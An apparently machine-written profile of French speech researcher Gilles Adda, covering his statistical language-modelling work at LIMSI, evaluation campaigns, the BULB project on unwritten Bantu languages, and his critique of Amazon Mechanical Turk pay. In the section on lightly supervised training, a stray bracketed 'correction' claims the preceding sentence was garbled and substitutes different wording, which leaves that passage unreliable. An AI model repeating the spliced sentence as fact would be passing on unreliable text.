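# Gilles Adda: speech recognition, language documentation and digital ethics in France

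## Who is Gilles Adda, and what did he do in speech recognition?

Gilles Adda is a French research engineer in speech and language processing. Since 1992 he has worked for the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at a computer science laboratory in Orsay, south of Paris. The laboratory was called LIMSI until 2021, when it merged with the neighbouring LRI to form LISN, now part of Université Paris-Saclay. His technical work has mainly been on statistical language models, the part of a speech recogniser that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. He has also built corpora (collections of recordings or texts, often annotated, used to study a language or train a system) and helped run tests that compare software from several laboratories. Later he worked on unwritten languages in the BULB project, co-wrote an Ethics and Big Data Charter, and sat on two national ethics committees,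 the CCNE and the CNPEN.

### Career

Adda studied solid mechanics at the École centrale de Lyon, an engineering school, and graduated in 1982. He then began a postgraduate course in numerical analysis but soon left it for computer science at Orsay. In a CNRS portrait (2010), he said he found computing more exciting than mechanics because it was young and full of unsolved problems.

While working on his doctorate, he took a job at a company called Systex, where from 1983 to 1987 he wrote software for subtitling television programmes for viewers with hearing loss. An operator typed phonetically in a shorthand called stenotypy, and the program converted this into letters and then into words on a microcomputer. Turning phonetic input into words is also a large part of the problem of French speech recognition, since French often has several spellings for one sound. His 1987 thesis approached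 automatic large-vocabulary recognition through syntax and the lexicon.

He then had a choice at LIMSI between a researcher's post and an engineer's. These are separate careers at the CNRS, where research engineers hold permanent posts building the methods, tools and data that research needs. Adda told the CNRS that he felt more like an engineer, enjoyed teamwork and didn't much want to write reports. He joined the laboratory in 1987, paid by the Ministry of Culture, to build word corpora, which were scarce at the time. The CNRS hired him in 1992, and he led LIMSI's work on linguistic modelling from then until 2011.

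In 2010 he received the CNRS Crystal medal, an award for engineers and technical staff. A year later he obtained his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, with a thesis on empirical methods and the statistical modelling of speech. Adda's CV of February 2020 also lists him as director of IMMI, a laboratory for multilingual and multimedia technology, in 2014 and 2015. It gives two dates for when he became head of LIMSI's department of language science and technology, 2020 in the list of jobs and 2017 in the list of administrative duties.

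He kept that role through the merger, for which Cohen and Rosset's *Projet* had set out a plan covering 2021 to 2024. LISN's organisation chart for January 2023, *Organigramme* (2023), lists him as head of the language department. By March 2024, Aurélie Névéol headed the department and Adda led one of its teams, M3 ("Models, Methods and Multilingualism"), according to LISN's *Organigramme mars* (2024). LISN's *Organigramme juillet* (2025) shows that Albert Rilliard had replaced him as team leader by July 2025. Adda stayed in the team as its only permanent research engineer, and LISN's *Organigramme avril* (2026) still lists him in that position in April 2026. According to LISN's *Models, Methods, and Multilingualism (M3)*, the team gives special attention to under-resourced languages, which have few recordings, texts or dictionaries that software can use.

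### How a statistical recogniser chose its words

Adda took up probabilistic methods early, before they were fashionable. The recognisers that he and his colleagues built in the 1990s and 2000s all rest on one formula. The software receives a sound signal X and has to output a sequence of words W. The best guess is the sequence with the highest probability given the signal, P(W|X). That quantity is hard to estimate directly, so engineers turned it around with Bayes' rule:

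P(W|X) = P(X|W) × P(W) / P(X)

P(X), the probability of the signal, is the same for every candidate sentence, so it does not affect the comparison. The recogniser therefore chooses the W that maximises P(X|W)P(W).

The first factor, P(X|W), is the acoustic model, which measures how well the sound fits the words. The software cuts the signal into short slices, typically a hundred per second, and describes the spectrum of each slice with a few dozen numbers. A pronunciation dictionary spells out each candidate word as a string of speech sounds, and a statistical model of each sound gives the probability that it would produce those slices.

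P(W) is the language model, which was Adda's speciality. It measures how plausible the words are as French or English, regardless of how they sound. Exact probabilities for whole sentences cannot be calculated, because most sentences occur only once. A trigram model instead assumes that each word depends only on the two words before it. The model estimates P(verre | boire, un), for example, by dividing the number of times "boire un verre" (to drink a glass) occurs in a large corpus by the number of times "boire un" occurs.

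French shows why the second factor matters. *Verre* (glass), *vers* (verse, or towards), *ver* (worm) and *vert* (green) all sound the same. When a speaker says "boire un verre de vin", to drink a glass of wine, the acoustic model gives the same score to "boire un vers de vin", so the language model has to settle the matter alone. With invented but realistic figures, the comparison runs like this:

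| Factor | with *verre* | with *vers* |
|---|---|---|
| P(this word, after "boire un") | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| P("de", after "un" and this word) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| P("vin", after this word and "de") | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.00000003 |

*Verre* scores more than a million times higher than *vers*. The small numbers in the right-hand column come from smoothing. "Boire un vers" may never occur in the corpus, and a raw count of zero would make the whole product zero and rule the phrase out. Smoothing methods avoid this by taking a little probability from the sequences that do occur and sharing it among those that do not.

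The method can fail when the word that determines the correct spelling is more than two words back. In "les enfants du voisin jouent dans le jardin" (the neighbour's children are playing in the garden), the plural *jouent* sounds identical to the singular *joue*. The two words before the verb, "du voisin", are singular. If "du voisin" occurs 800 times in the corpus, followed 8 times by *joue* and twice by *jouent*, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0025, and the recogniser writes the wrong form. *Enfants*, which shows that the verb should be plural, is one position too far back to be counted. In the CNRS portrait, Adda called French homophones "real traps" and argued that automatic processing has limits beyond which someone has to add knowledge of the language.

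Longer histories would help, but there isn't enough data for them. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million pairs and 8 trillion triples, and no corpus of the time came near to covering them. One remedy is to group words into classes and count sequences of classes. With 500 classes, there are only 250,000 pairs to estimate. The model predicts the class of the next word from the class of the last one, then the word from its class. Good classes are hard to find, and Michèle Jardino and Adda worked on this problem in 1993 and 1994. Their papers on it are among the earliest on language modelling listed in *Gilles Adda*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp. They used simulated annealing, a search method that here moves words between classes at random and keeps the moves that improve the result. Early on, it also keeps some moves that make the result worse, so that the search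 does not get stuck in a mediocre grouping.

The usual measure of success is the word error rate. One aligns the output with a correct transcript, counts the words that the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the sentence about the neighbour's children comes out as "et les enfants du voisin joue dans jardin". The recogniser has inserted *et*, substituted *joue* for *jouent* and deleted *le*. The correct sentence has eight words, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100% for a very bad system.

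The measure is appealing mostly because it is simple and hard to dispute. But it counts every error equally, however much the error changes the meaning. Writing *joue* for *jouent*, which sounds the same, would mislead nobody, yet it counts as much as omitting a "pas" and turning a denial into an admission.

### The LIMSI systems

The first large systems Adda worked on at LIMSI, mostly with Jean-Luc Gauvain, Lori Lamel and Martine Adda-Decker, transcribed dictation. From 1993 the group published on continuous dictation by any speaker, in French and in English. It tested the English system on the *Wall Street Journal* task of ARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The conditions were good, with one person at a time reading newspaper prose aloud.

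The group next worked on broadcast news, which was much messier. A programme mixes a presenter in a studio with telephone interviews, music and people who talk without a script, and nothing marks where one speaker stops. The software therefore has to partition the audio before transcribing it. It separates speech from other sounds, cuts the speech where the speaker or the channel changes, and groups the pieces that seem to come from the same person, so that the acoustic model can adapt to each voice. *The LIMSI Broadcast News transcription system* (Gauvain, Lamel and Adda, 2002), published in the journal *Speech Communication*, describes the system in full.

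That article probably won the journal's best paper award for 2004, which Adda lists on his CV without naming the paper. His only other articles in *Speech Communication* date from 1994 and 2005, and the first seems too early for the award and the second too late.

News also changes daily, which is a problem for a language model built from counts of old text. A name nobody knew last month may be in every bulletin this week. Langzhou Chen, Adda and others at LIMSI worked on the problem from 2001, partly with methods from information retrieval. The idea is to use a rough first transcript as a search query, fetch texts on the same subject, adjust the language model to them and transcribe again.

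Acoustic models needed hours of speech with exact transcripts, which are expensive to produce. Lamel, Gauvain and Adda published a series of papers in 2001 and 2002 on "lightly supervised" training, which uses approximate transcripts such as closed captions, and on training with no transcripts at all. In both cases, an early version of the recogniser transcribes new audio, and its output, errors included, becomes training material for the next version.

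(Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "Of all this work, it is the part closest to current practice.")

LIMSI's largest collaboration in speech recognition was with the American company BBN in EARS, a speech-to-text programme of DARPA (formerly ARPA). The partners worked on broadcast news and telephone conversations, and Matsoukas, Gauvain and thirteen colleagues, including Adda, described the combined system in a 2006 paper. Combining two recognisers that were developed separately helps because they make different mistakes, so one can often correct the other, but it takes more computing time. The title of a 2005 paper on the telephone system includes "20xRT", for twenty times real time, which allows twenty hours of processing for one hour of speech.

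The same methods are harder to apply to small languages. Luxembourgish has little written text and unsettled spelling, and its speakers switch to German or French mid-sentence, so a trigram model has little text to train on, and much of it is in the wrong language. In *Automatic language identity tagging on word and sentence-level in multilingual text sources* (2014), Lavergne, Adda and colleagues first annotated a set of difficult mixed sentences by hand and tested a program that identifies the language of each word. They then used the program to select Luxembourgish text from the web, and built a lexicon and language models from it. The resulting recogniser had a word error rate of 25% on development data from Quaero, a research programme on multimedia and multilingual documents. That is too high for a usable transcript, but it can be low enough for finding a topic in an archive. Error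 rates also tend to be lower on development data than on new data, because a system's builders can tune it on the development data.

### Evaluation campaigns

In an evaluation campaign, several laboratories test their systems on the same data, under the same scoring rules. The organisers collect material and annotate it by hand. They hand out one part for training and tuning, and keep the answers to the rest. The participants receive the test material on a fixed date, then return their output for scoring. Without a shared test, each laboratory would choose its own data, and nobody could compare the results.

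GRACE, which Adda, Mariani and colleagues (1998) presented in *The GRACE french part-of-speech tagging evaluation task*, applied the idea to software that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. This is hard because the same word can have different labels in different readings of a sentence. In a well-known French example, "La petite brise la glace" can mean "the little girl breaks the ice" (article, noun, verb, article, noun) or "the little breeze chills her" (article, adjective, noun, pronoun, verb). A tagger that picks the wrong reading gets only the first of the five labels right.

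Agreeing on the rules of such a test takes work. Taggers may use different sets of labels, so the organisers need a common set and a way to translate into it. Taggers may also divide text into words differently; for example, "parce que" (because) can count as one word or two. Benoît Habert, Adda and others wrote a separate paper on that question in the same year. A high overall score can also mislead, because most words in running text are easy to tag, and a single percentage hides the differences that matter, which are in the few hard cases.

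Some fifteen years later, ETAPE tested speech processing on French television and radio, as the third campaign in a series that began with ESTER. Gravier, Adda and colleagues (2012) described its corpus of 30 hours of broadcasts, which covered a wide range of topics and emphasised spontaneous speech and passages with several speakers. The tasks included transcription, overlapping speech, recognising the same speaker across programmes, and extracting complex names of people, places and the like.

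Adda had already studied overlapping speech. In 2008, he and his colleagues annotated political interviews to see how interruptions relate to hesitations and repetitions, and proposed measures of how often a speaker attacks and how often the other resists. People in debates often talk over each other, which a test on prepared speech alone would miss.

Galibert, Leixa and colleagues (2014), with Adda as a co-author, published the ETAPE results without naming the systems. Anonymity makes it easier for a company to enter a contest it might lose. Without the names, readers can judge from the published scores how hard the tasks were, but not which laboratory's method worked best.

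Neither campaign measured whether the output was good enough for anyone's purpose, but other tests came closer. From 2007 to 2009 Adda and his LIMSI colleagues entered QAst, in which systems answered questions from speech transcripts, so a recognition error mattered only if it made a system miss the answer. He also helped to organise Quaero's tests of question answering on web pages, with about 2.5 million documents each for English and French. These tests included "how" and "why" questions as well as factual ones (Quintard, Galibert and colleagues, 2010).

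### Industry, gender in the media, and neural models

According to his CV, Adda helped create Vocapia, a speech technology company, and served as its scientific adviser. The CV also lists a software licence contract with the firm.

The more recent Gender Equality Monitor project, coordinated by France's national audiovisual institute (INA), uses speech processing to study the place of women on radio and television. Adda, Buet and colleagues (2023) reported on LISN's part in the project in *Projet Gender Equality Monitor (GEM)*. The team studied how voices vary with gender and age over time, and built a system that estimates how feminine a voice sounds to listeners. It also compared the voices of male and female politicians and found that commentators' written descriptions of those voices did not match their acoustic properties. The work also included measuring social biases in language models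 across several languages and cultures.

Neural networks now handle both halves of the old formula, and often merge them. *Speech Language Models for Under-Represented Languages* (Sy, Doucouré and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, a system for the West African language Wolof that joins a neural speech encoder to a large language model. The system transcribes Wolof better than the encoder alone and can also translate speech.

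Adda's latest papers in the ACL Anthology, from 2024, are about a neural model of this newer kind. Fily, Wisniewski and colleagues (2024), with Adda as a co-author, asked what a multilingual speech model retains from a recording when it turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers). In their ABX tests, recordings A and B differ in some respect, such as the room, and a third recording, X, matches A in that respect. If the vector for X is reliably closer to A's than to B's, the model has encoded the difference. The vectors reflected room acoustics, the genre of speech and phonetic content. Vectors that each covered a long stretch of audio were better for telling apart the circumstances of a recording, and those that covered a short stretch were better for telling apart speech sounds. This matters to linguists who compare recordings from different field trips, because the vectors for two recordings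 may differ because of the room.

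## How did he and his colleagues try to document unwritten languages?

LIMSI's recognisers learned from transcribed speech and large amounts of text, and most languages have little of either. *Innovative technologies for under-resourced language documentation* (Adda, Adda-Decker and colleagues, 2016) estimated that fewer than 1% of the world's 7,000 languages have even a minimally adequate amount of data. It also cited estimates that half of today's languages will die out this century. Linguists can record the last speakers, but someone then has to transcribe and translate the recordings. Transcribing fifty hours of speech by hand can take hundreds of hours, according to *Computational Language Documentation by 2025*, the French research funding agency ANR's summary of one of Adda's later projects. Unwritten languages also have no agreed spelling for transcribers to use.

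The French-German project Breaking the Unwritten Language Barrier (BULB) tried to make up for the lack of written text. Many people who speak an unwritten language also speak a written one, such as French. If they translate their recordings aloud into French, software can transcribe the French and use it as a guide to the original.

BULB worked on three Bantu languages: Basaa, with about 300,000 speakers in Cameroon; Myene, with about 46,000 in Gabon; and Mboshi (or Embosi), with about 150,000 in Congo-Brazzaville. None was on the verge of disappearing, though researchers who wanted to study how children learn Myene could not find any children to take part. The team chose these languages partly because native-speaker linguists were already working on each one, which let the team check the software's output against existing analyses.

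Adda led the French side of BULB. *ANR contracts*, a page from the partner laboratory LLACAN, lists him and Sebastian Stüker of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) as principal investigators and dates the project from March 2015 to February 2018. *Breaking the unwritten language barrier*, by Adda, Stüker and colleagues, lists the two leaders first and the other authors alphabetically. The Berlin linguistics institute ZAS lists Adda under IMMI, the laboratory he directed when BULB began. The IMMI team was to work with KIT on matching the Bantu recordings to their French translations.

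### The plan, step by step

The team first set out to record about 100 hours of each language, which it judged enough for reliable models. To collect the recordings, the LIG laboratory in Grenoble extended Aikuma, an Android app by Steven Bird and colleagues, into LIG-Aikuma.

Field recordings are often hard to transcribe because the best storytellers may be old, with weak voices and few teeth, and there may be background noise. So a second speaker listens to each recording one segment at a time and repeats it slowly and clearly, which linguists call respeaking. Someone then translates each segment aloud into French, and the app links the matching segments of the three recordings.

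Next, software transcribes the French as words and the Bantu speech as phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language. A recogniser can pool phonemes from several well-studied languages, but it then has to map any unfamiliar sound to one in that pool. KIT tried a more flexible method that can find sounds none of the training languages contains. According to *Das Überwinden der Schranke zu ungeschriebenen Sprachen*, the final summary of BULB from the German research funder DFG, the software first found where each sound began and ended, then estimated how the speaker had produced it, and grouped similar sounds together.

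The last automatic step is alignment. Suppose the French word *chef* (chief) appears in the translations of thirty utterances, and one string of phonemes recurs in most of them and hardly anywhere else. That string is probably the word for "chief". Statistical translation models make this comparison for all the words at once, and the results could give linguists a first draft of a dictionary.

Mboshi makes this harder because a vowel disappears before another vowel at about 40% of word boundaries. For example, *okondzi* (chief) followed by *ásɛri* (said) is pronounced *okondzásɛri*, so the word for "chief" loses its last vowel and there is no audible gap between the words.

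### What the project recorded

The team collected roughly half of what it had planned:

| Language | Planned | Latest reported total |
|---|---|---|
| Basaa | 100 hours | about 55 hours, with French translations |
| Myene | 100 hours | 44 hours by 2016, including 20 from before the project |
| Mboshi | 100 hours | over 50 hours, of which about 20 respoken and translated |

*Parallel Corpora in Mboshi (Bantu C25, Congo-Brazzaville)*, by Rialland, Adda-Decker and colleagues (2018), describes the Mboshi recordings. About 25 hours are debates among two to five people, on subjects such as mushrooms, sorcery, immigration and what people ate before the region got a good road. The speakers were told not to talk over one another. There are also about 15 hours of comments on photographs, readings from the Bible, and nearly six hours of one person conjugating 50 verbs. Linguists want material like the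 conjugations because it covers a lot of grammar quickly, whereas engineers mostly want large amounts of data.

Respeaking was harder than the team expected because the speakers kept returning to their normal, often fast, pace. The work also depended heavily on Guy-Noël Kouarata, a linguist and native speaker who moderated the debates, took the 1,500 photographs and recorded the French translations. By 2018, the team had transcribed only 1 hour and 10 minutes of the debates by hand.

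The LIG-Aikuma app worked, and linguists used it in the field. In its description of the project, ZAS also mentioned providing communities with tools such as writing systems, dictionaries and grammars. None of these appears among the results in the DFG's final summary, which are mainly recordings, the app and methods for analysing speech.

### Finding words in a stream of sounds

The team published a smaller and tidier Mboshi-French corpus for experiments. *A Very Low Resource Language Speech Corpus for Computational Language Documentation Experiments* (Godard, Adda and colleagues, 2017) describes 5,130 utterances by three speakers, with 4,616 for training and 514 for development. The sentences came from a dictionary and a fieldwork manual, and the speakers read them from a tablet. Since written Mboshi and French versions already existed, the corpus is good for testing software, but it doesn't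 test respeaking or spoken translation.

One test was to find the words in an utterance without a dictionary. The simplest programs rely on repetition. They give a higher score to divisions of an utterance whose pieces also occur elsewhere, and they penalise new pieces, especially long ones.

Take the invented string *bakitulomi*. Suppose that, in the program's current analysis of the other utterances, *ba* makes up 10% of the words, *kitu* 5% and *lomi* 4%. A piece that has not occurred before gets a probability of 0.02, divided by ten for each of its phonemes. Three of the possible divisions then score as follows:

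| Division | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ba + kitu + lomi | 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| bakitu + lomi | 0.00000002 × 0.04 | 0.0000000008 |
| bakitulomi | (one new piece) | 0.000000000002 |

The program chooses three words. It does not know the percentages in advance, so it starts with a rough division of the whole corpus and revises the boundaries again and again, updating its counts as it goes. (The program that the team used as a baseline also takes account of the preceding word.)

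But suppose that *ba-* is a plural prefix, as it often is in Bantu languages, and *bakitu* is one word. The program has split it because *ba* is so frequent. An adaptor grammar can avoid this mistake because it lets a linguist write rules, for example that a word consists of an optional prefix and a stem. Suppose half of all words have a prefix, 30% of prefixes are *ba-*, and *kitu* and *lomi* make up 5% and 4% of stems. Then *bakitu* has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0075, and *lomi*, without a prefix, has a probability of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Multiplying them gives the two-word division a probability of 0.00015. To keep *ba* as a separate word, the program would have to treat it as a stem. If only one stem in a thousand is *ba*, the three-word division is 600 times less probable. The grammar also "adapts" by storing whole words it has built, such as *bakitu*, so that it can reuse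 them.

Godard, Besacier, Adda and colleagues (2018) tested 162 adaptor grammars on Mboshi and Myene in *Adaptor Grammars for the Linguist*. The grammars combined different rules for sentences, words, syllables and consonants, from very general rules to ones specific to these languages. The researchers scored each grammar by token F, which combines the share of proposed words that are correct with the share of real words found. The best grammar raised the score from a baseline of 34.34 to 64.78 out of 100 for Mboshi, and from 44.48 to 72.62 for Myene. Myene is probably easier because its sentences are shorter, which gives the program more of the word boundaries in advance.

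These are large gains, but the input was text that linguists had already transcribed, without tones. The researchers also identified the best of the 162 grammars by comparing the output with the correct answers, which a linguist starting on a new language would not have. This may be less of a problem, at least for Mboshi, because the best grammar used a general Bantu pattern of prefixes, stem and suffixes that a linguist could write down at the start. The grammars can also help to test linguistic hypotheses. Bantu specialists have long debated whether combinations such as *mb* and *nd* are single consonants, and treating them as single consonants improved the results for Mboshi with some of the simpler word rules.

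Working from raw audio was much harder. In the 2017 experiments, Godard and colleagues used KIT's software to find sound units in the recordings, then ran the baseline program on those units. The best token F was 2.9, too low to be useful in practice. The same program reached 26.2 when given the correct phonemes, so errors in recognising the sounds explain most of the failure.

These tests did not use the French translations, although translation was central to BULB's plan. *How Does Language Influence Documentation Workflow* (2019) describes a later experiment that did use translations and extended the corpus to several languages. Translations into languages more similar to Mboshi gave better word boundaries, and combining several languages improved them further.

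### Do linguists want these tools?

Many field linguists still work by hand. According to the ANR summary, this is because the software keeps changing, its interfaces are unfinished, and too few case studies show that the tools are useful. Godard and colleagues added that linguists and computer scientists often disagree about which problems are interesting. An engineer may get a good paper out of a program that raises a score from 34 to 65, even if it doesn't help a linguist work through recordings.

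Earlier research found that some people in some speaker communities prefer to transcribe without a machine's draft. Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, tested whether a draft saves time for Ikema, a Japanese island language with about 1,300 speakers. Two people each transcribed half of a recording from scratch and corrected a draft of the other half. With the draft, an expert worked 19% faster and a learner 23% faster, and both found the work somewhat easier. They had drafts for opposite halves, so an easier half can't explain both results. But the test covered only two people, neither of them a native speaker, and less than four minutes of speech.

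Another objection is that full transcription is the wrong goal. *Enabling Interactive Transcription in an Indigenous Community* (2020) tests an alternative in which software searches recordings for a few known words and a person checks the matches. On the Mboshi corpus, the lexicon grew from 20 words to 100 in five rounds, though the researchers only simulated the person's part.

Some objections would remain even if the software were faster. A recogniser has to use a particular spelling, which may then gain an authority that the community never agreed to. Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that some Ikema speakers find the Japanese script in their dataset hard to read, but say they do not mean to impose it. Another concern is that outsiders will take a community's language data and give little back. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, a paper from Meta, reply that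 leaving these languages without speech technology also does harm, and that developers should pay speakers, work with local organisations and release their models openly. This is only a partial answer, because payment and open release do not by themselves give a community a say in what happens to its recordings.

### Computational Language Documentation by 2025

Adda next coordinated Computational Language Documentation by 2025, a project meant to address the complaint that linguists didn't use the tools. It started in February 2020 with 464,667 euros from the ANR for three years. The team planned to work with existing recordings instead of making new ones, and to employ an experienced field linguist full-time to help design and test the software. The languages were Mboshi, Kakabe (a Mande language), Yongning Na (related to Chinese and Tibetan) and three languages of the Nakh-Daghestanian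 family: Khinalug, Kryz and Budugh. Besides transcribing phonemes and finding words, the software was to transcribe tones and add word-by-word translations. The DFG lists the German part of the project as running from 2019 to 2025, with Jan Niehues replacing Stüker as an applicant in 2022.

Both funders' pages describe the project's plans rather than its results, so it is harder to tell what it produced. The 2024 study Adda co-wrote on what speech models retain from a recording fits the project's aims and is probably connected with it. His ACL Anthology page also lists a 2020 experiment in extracting verb conjugations from recordings of regional varieties in central France, but this more likely belongs to a separate project on those varieties led by his co-author Nicolas Quint. Neither paper shows that field linguists adopted a finished tool.

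### Speech models in 2025 and 2026

BULB tried to work with almost no transcriptions. Newer systems start from a model already trained on huge amounts of speech in many languages, so a few hours of transcribed speech in a new language can be enough to adapt it. For Ikema, Taguchi and colleagues used 6.33 hours, and their best model had a character error rate of 14.8% (like the word error rate, but counting characters). But most of the speech came from one man. On the new recording in the timing test, a version that wrote in Japanese script differed from the two people's transcriptions by 25% and 30%. Those two transcriptions differed from each other by 17% of characters and 46% of words, partly because the two people disagreed about where words begin and end.

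Meta's Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages. Keren and colleagues report a character error rate of 10% or less for 78% of the 1,570 languages they tested. Much of the test material comes from a collection of mainly religious readings, which are easier to transcribe than conversation. One version of the model had an error rate of 2.9% on that collection and 20.3% on recordings Meta commissioned from native speakers.

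The system can also attempt a language it was not trained to transcribe if the user supplies a few transcribed recordings. With ten examples, the average error rate on 32 such languages was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples. Half of the 32 were well-resourced languages such as German, which have a settled spelling. Someone still has to choose a spelling system for an unwritten language before making even ten examples.

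Transcription remains a bottleneck in fieldwork, according to *Easper* (2026), although linguists have begun to use adapted models for full transcripts. A linguist who has a hundred hours of audio but time to transcribe only two still has little evidence on whether to start with the cleanest recordings or those with the most varied vocabulary.

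## What has he argued about the ethics of language data?

One way around the transcription bottleneck is to split the work into tiny tasks and pay people online a few cents for each. By 2010 many language researchers were doing this through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Adda came to criticize the practice, mainly for its low pay and lack of protection for workers, but he also doubted that the data were as good or as cheap as people claimed. He later helped write a charter under which data producers should document who did the work and on what terms.

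Adda and Mariani (2010) gave an early version of the argument in a workshop talk, *Language resources & Amazon Mechanical Turk*. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) developed it in *Amazon Mechanical Turk: Gold Mine or Coal Mine?*, an opinion piece for the journal *Computational Linguistics*. Adda also wrote a longer French paper with Benoît Sagot, Karën Fort, Joseph Mariani and Bernard Lang, *Un turc mécanique pour les ressources linguistiques* (2011).

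### Who does the work?

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005. "Requesters" post small tasks on the platform, such as translating a sentence for five cents, and "Turkers" choose which ones to do. In November 2010, Fort and her co-authors searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing research, and found 86 papers that had used the platform. Of these, 35 came from the *Workshop on Creating Speech and Language Data with Amazon’s Mechanical Turk* (2010).

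Many requesters imagined a huge crowd of people amusing themselves in their spare time. Amazon had more than 500,000 registered workers but did not publish how many were active, so Fort and colleagues made their own estimate. In a survey by the computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis, 1,000 workers reported doing between 138,654 and 395,106 tasks a week in total. Ipeirotis also ran a website that counted about 700,000 tasks a week on the whole platform. But the site missed tasks that workers finished within an hour, and it counted a task once even if several people did it. He suggested multiplying by 1.7 and by 5 to correct for this:

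700,000 × 1.7 × 5 = 5,950,000 tasks a week

That many tasks would take 15,059 workers at the higher rate in the survey and 42,912 at the lower rate. The most active fifth of workers, which would be between 3,011 and 8,582 people, did 80% of the tasks.

These numbers are less precise than they look. If an average of three people did each task instead of five, the estimate would fall to between 9,000 and 26,000 workers. The true number could also be higher, because people who answer surveys on the platform may be more active than most. Even twice the upper estimate would be less than a fifth of the registered workers.

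The surveys also suggested that Mechanical Turk was more than a hobby for many workers. About 20% called it their main source of income, and another 50% called it a secondary one. About 20% (30% in India) said they needed the money to cover basic expenses. By May 2010, about half of all workers were in India.

In their talk, Adda and Mariani assumed that the workers who needed the money were largely the same people as the most active ones. From this, they estimated a more than 80% chance that a task would go to someone who treated it as a job. A more cautious estimate in the 2011 article was that people with no larger source of income did just over a third of the tasks, which is still too large a share to dismiss as a pastime. Sagot and colleagues added that agencies had long employed people to transcribe and translate, and that these tasks were still work when done online.

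### Pay and legal protection

Average pay was below two dollars an hour. *Crowdsourcing for Language Resource Development* (2014), an update that Adda wrote with Fort, Sagot, Mariani and Alain Couillault, cited estimates of $1.25 and $1.38. One project offered half a cent for transcribing about five seconds of telephone speech. A worker who took 25 seconds over each piece would earn 72 cents an hour. All these figures date from around 2010, and the averages don't account for a dollar going much further in India than in the United States.

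Fort, Adda and Cohen attributed the low pay on Mechanical Turk to mistrust. They rejected the explanation that there were too many workers, because requesters often struggled to find enough of them. They compared the platform to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one and so offer a low price. Owners of good cars then stay away, which makes buyers warier still. On Mechanical Turk, the equivalent of bad cars was spammers, who answered at random or used a program. Amazon's reputation system did a poor job of exposing them, and requesters feared that higher pay would attract more. So pay stayed low, good workers left and inexperienced ones took their place.

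Sagot and his co-authors supported this account with a survey in which 70% of workers had been on the platform for less than six months. But a fast-growing platform will have many newcomers even if nobody leaves. Their Korean example also suggests that supply and demand did matter. Researchers who offered $5 per hour of Korean audio could not find enough qualified transcribers and had to raise the price about sevenfold.

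Payment by the task makes low wages harder to notice, because workers don't know their hourly rate until they have finished. Some set a daily target, such as five dollars, and work until they reach it. Workers also had no union and little recourse if a requester refused to pay for work they had done properly. Amazon treated them as independent contractors, responsible for their own taxes and social contributions. Sagot and colleagues called it hypocritical to expect this of people who earned so little.

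In the French paper, Adda and Mariani argued that the arrangement was even more doubtful under French law. If the workers were employees, someone was employing them without declaring it, and if they were selling a service, they had to register as a business. American law was less clear, but they cited a legal scholar who thought that workers might be able to claim employee status. At least one university, worried about such claims, forbade spending grant money on the platform. Adda and Mariani also pointed out that researchers who had promised not to pass on a dataset would break that promise by posting it in pieces for unknown people to work on.

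### Quality and hidden costs

Adda and his co-authors accepted that Mechanical Turk could produce useful data. Its transcriptions and translations were good enough to train and test statistical systems, and combining several people's answers could bring the quality close to an expert's. Results were worse on harder tasks. Earlier research had found that non-experts could match experts at choosing the right meaning of a word when each word had about three meanings, but in a later test with an average of 9.5 meanings per word, a few trained annotators did better than a larger number of Turkers. In another study, Turkers who judged automatic summaries could not reproduce the experts' ranking of the summarization systems.

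The low published prices also rarely included the time spent designing the interface, catching spammers and checking answers. One team needed doctoral students to validate the workers' output. Requesters could not be sure that workers were native speakers, even if they asked for them.

Fort, Adda and Cohen worried most about the long-term effect on research budgets. If funders got used to Mechanical Turk prices, they might favour projects that promised ten or a hundred times more data for the same money, and researchers who wanted to pay normal wages would struggle to get grants. They gave no example of a funder that had already favoured such projects for this reason.

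### What could replace it?

The alternatives that Adda and his co-authors proposed fall roughly into two groups: using less human labour and treating workers better. One way to reduce labour is to have a program label a text first, so that an expert only has to correct it. In an experiment by Fort and Sagot on marking parts of speech, 50 sentences labelled by hand in about 40 minutes were enough to train a helpful program. With its help, an expert could label 10,000 sentences in about 100 hours, compared with about 133 hours at the initial manual speed. By these figures, which Sagot and colleagues called very rough, the method saves about a quarter of the time, whereas Mechanical Turk was expected to cut costs by nine-tenths or more.

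Online games can collect a lot of data without paying wages. In the ESP game, players scored points when they gave an image the same label as someone else, and they produced 1.3 million labels within months. But games need a task that people enjoy. Sagot and colleagues also admitted that the line between playing and working isn't clear, since some games offer shopping vouchers as prizes.

Other platforms could also offer better terms. In 2010, Adda and Mariani mentioned one with a minimum wage of two dollars an hour, hardly more than the pay they were criticising. In later papers, Adda and his co-authors preferred Samasource, a non-profit that they said trained poor workers and paid them fairly. They also suggested that researchers set up their own European platform, and that learned societies award a label to data that met standards of quality and ethics.

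### The case for crowdsourcing

Supporters of crowdsourcing could point to projects that would not have happened without it. In their talk, Adda and Mariani put the cost of transcribing an hour of speech at ten dollars and called crowdsourcing an opportunity to create missing data. Few funders will pay the full price for small languages. In the report *Crowdsourcing for Speech* (2014), Adda, Mariani, Laurent Besacier and Hadrien Gelas acknowledged that crowdsourcing could reach speakers of any language almost at once.

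Workers may benefit too. *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (2019) describes Karya, a platform that offers digital work to people on low incomes in India. In one test, people in rural areas typed up handwritten Hindi and Marathi documents with 96.7% accuracy. The paper presents such work as a supplement to workers' daily wages. Karya is evidence that poor pay and poor data are not inevitable, but it doesn't refute criticisms of Mechanical Turk, which had different rules and pay.

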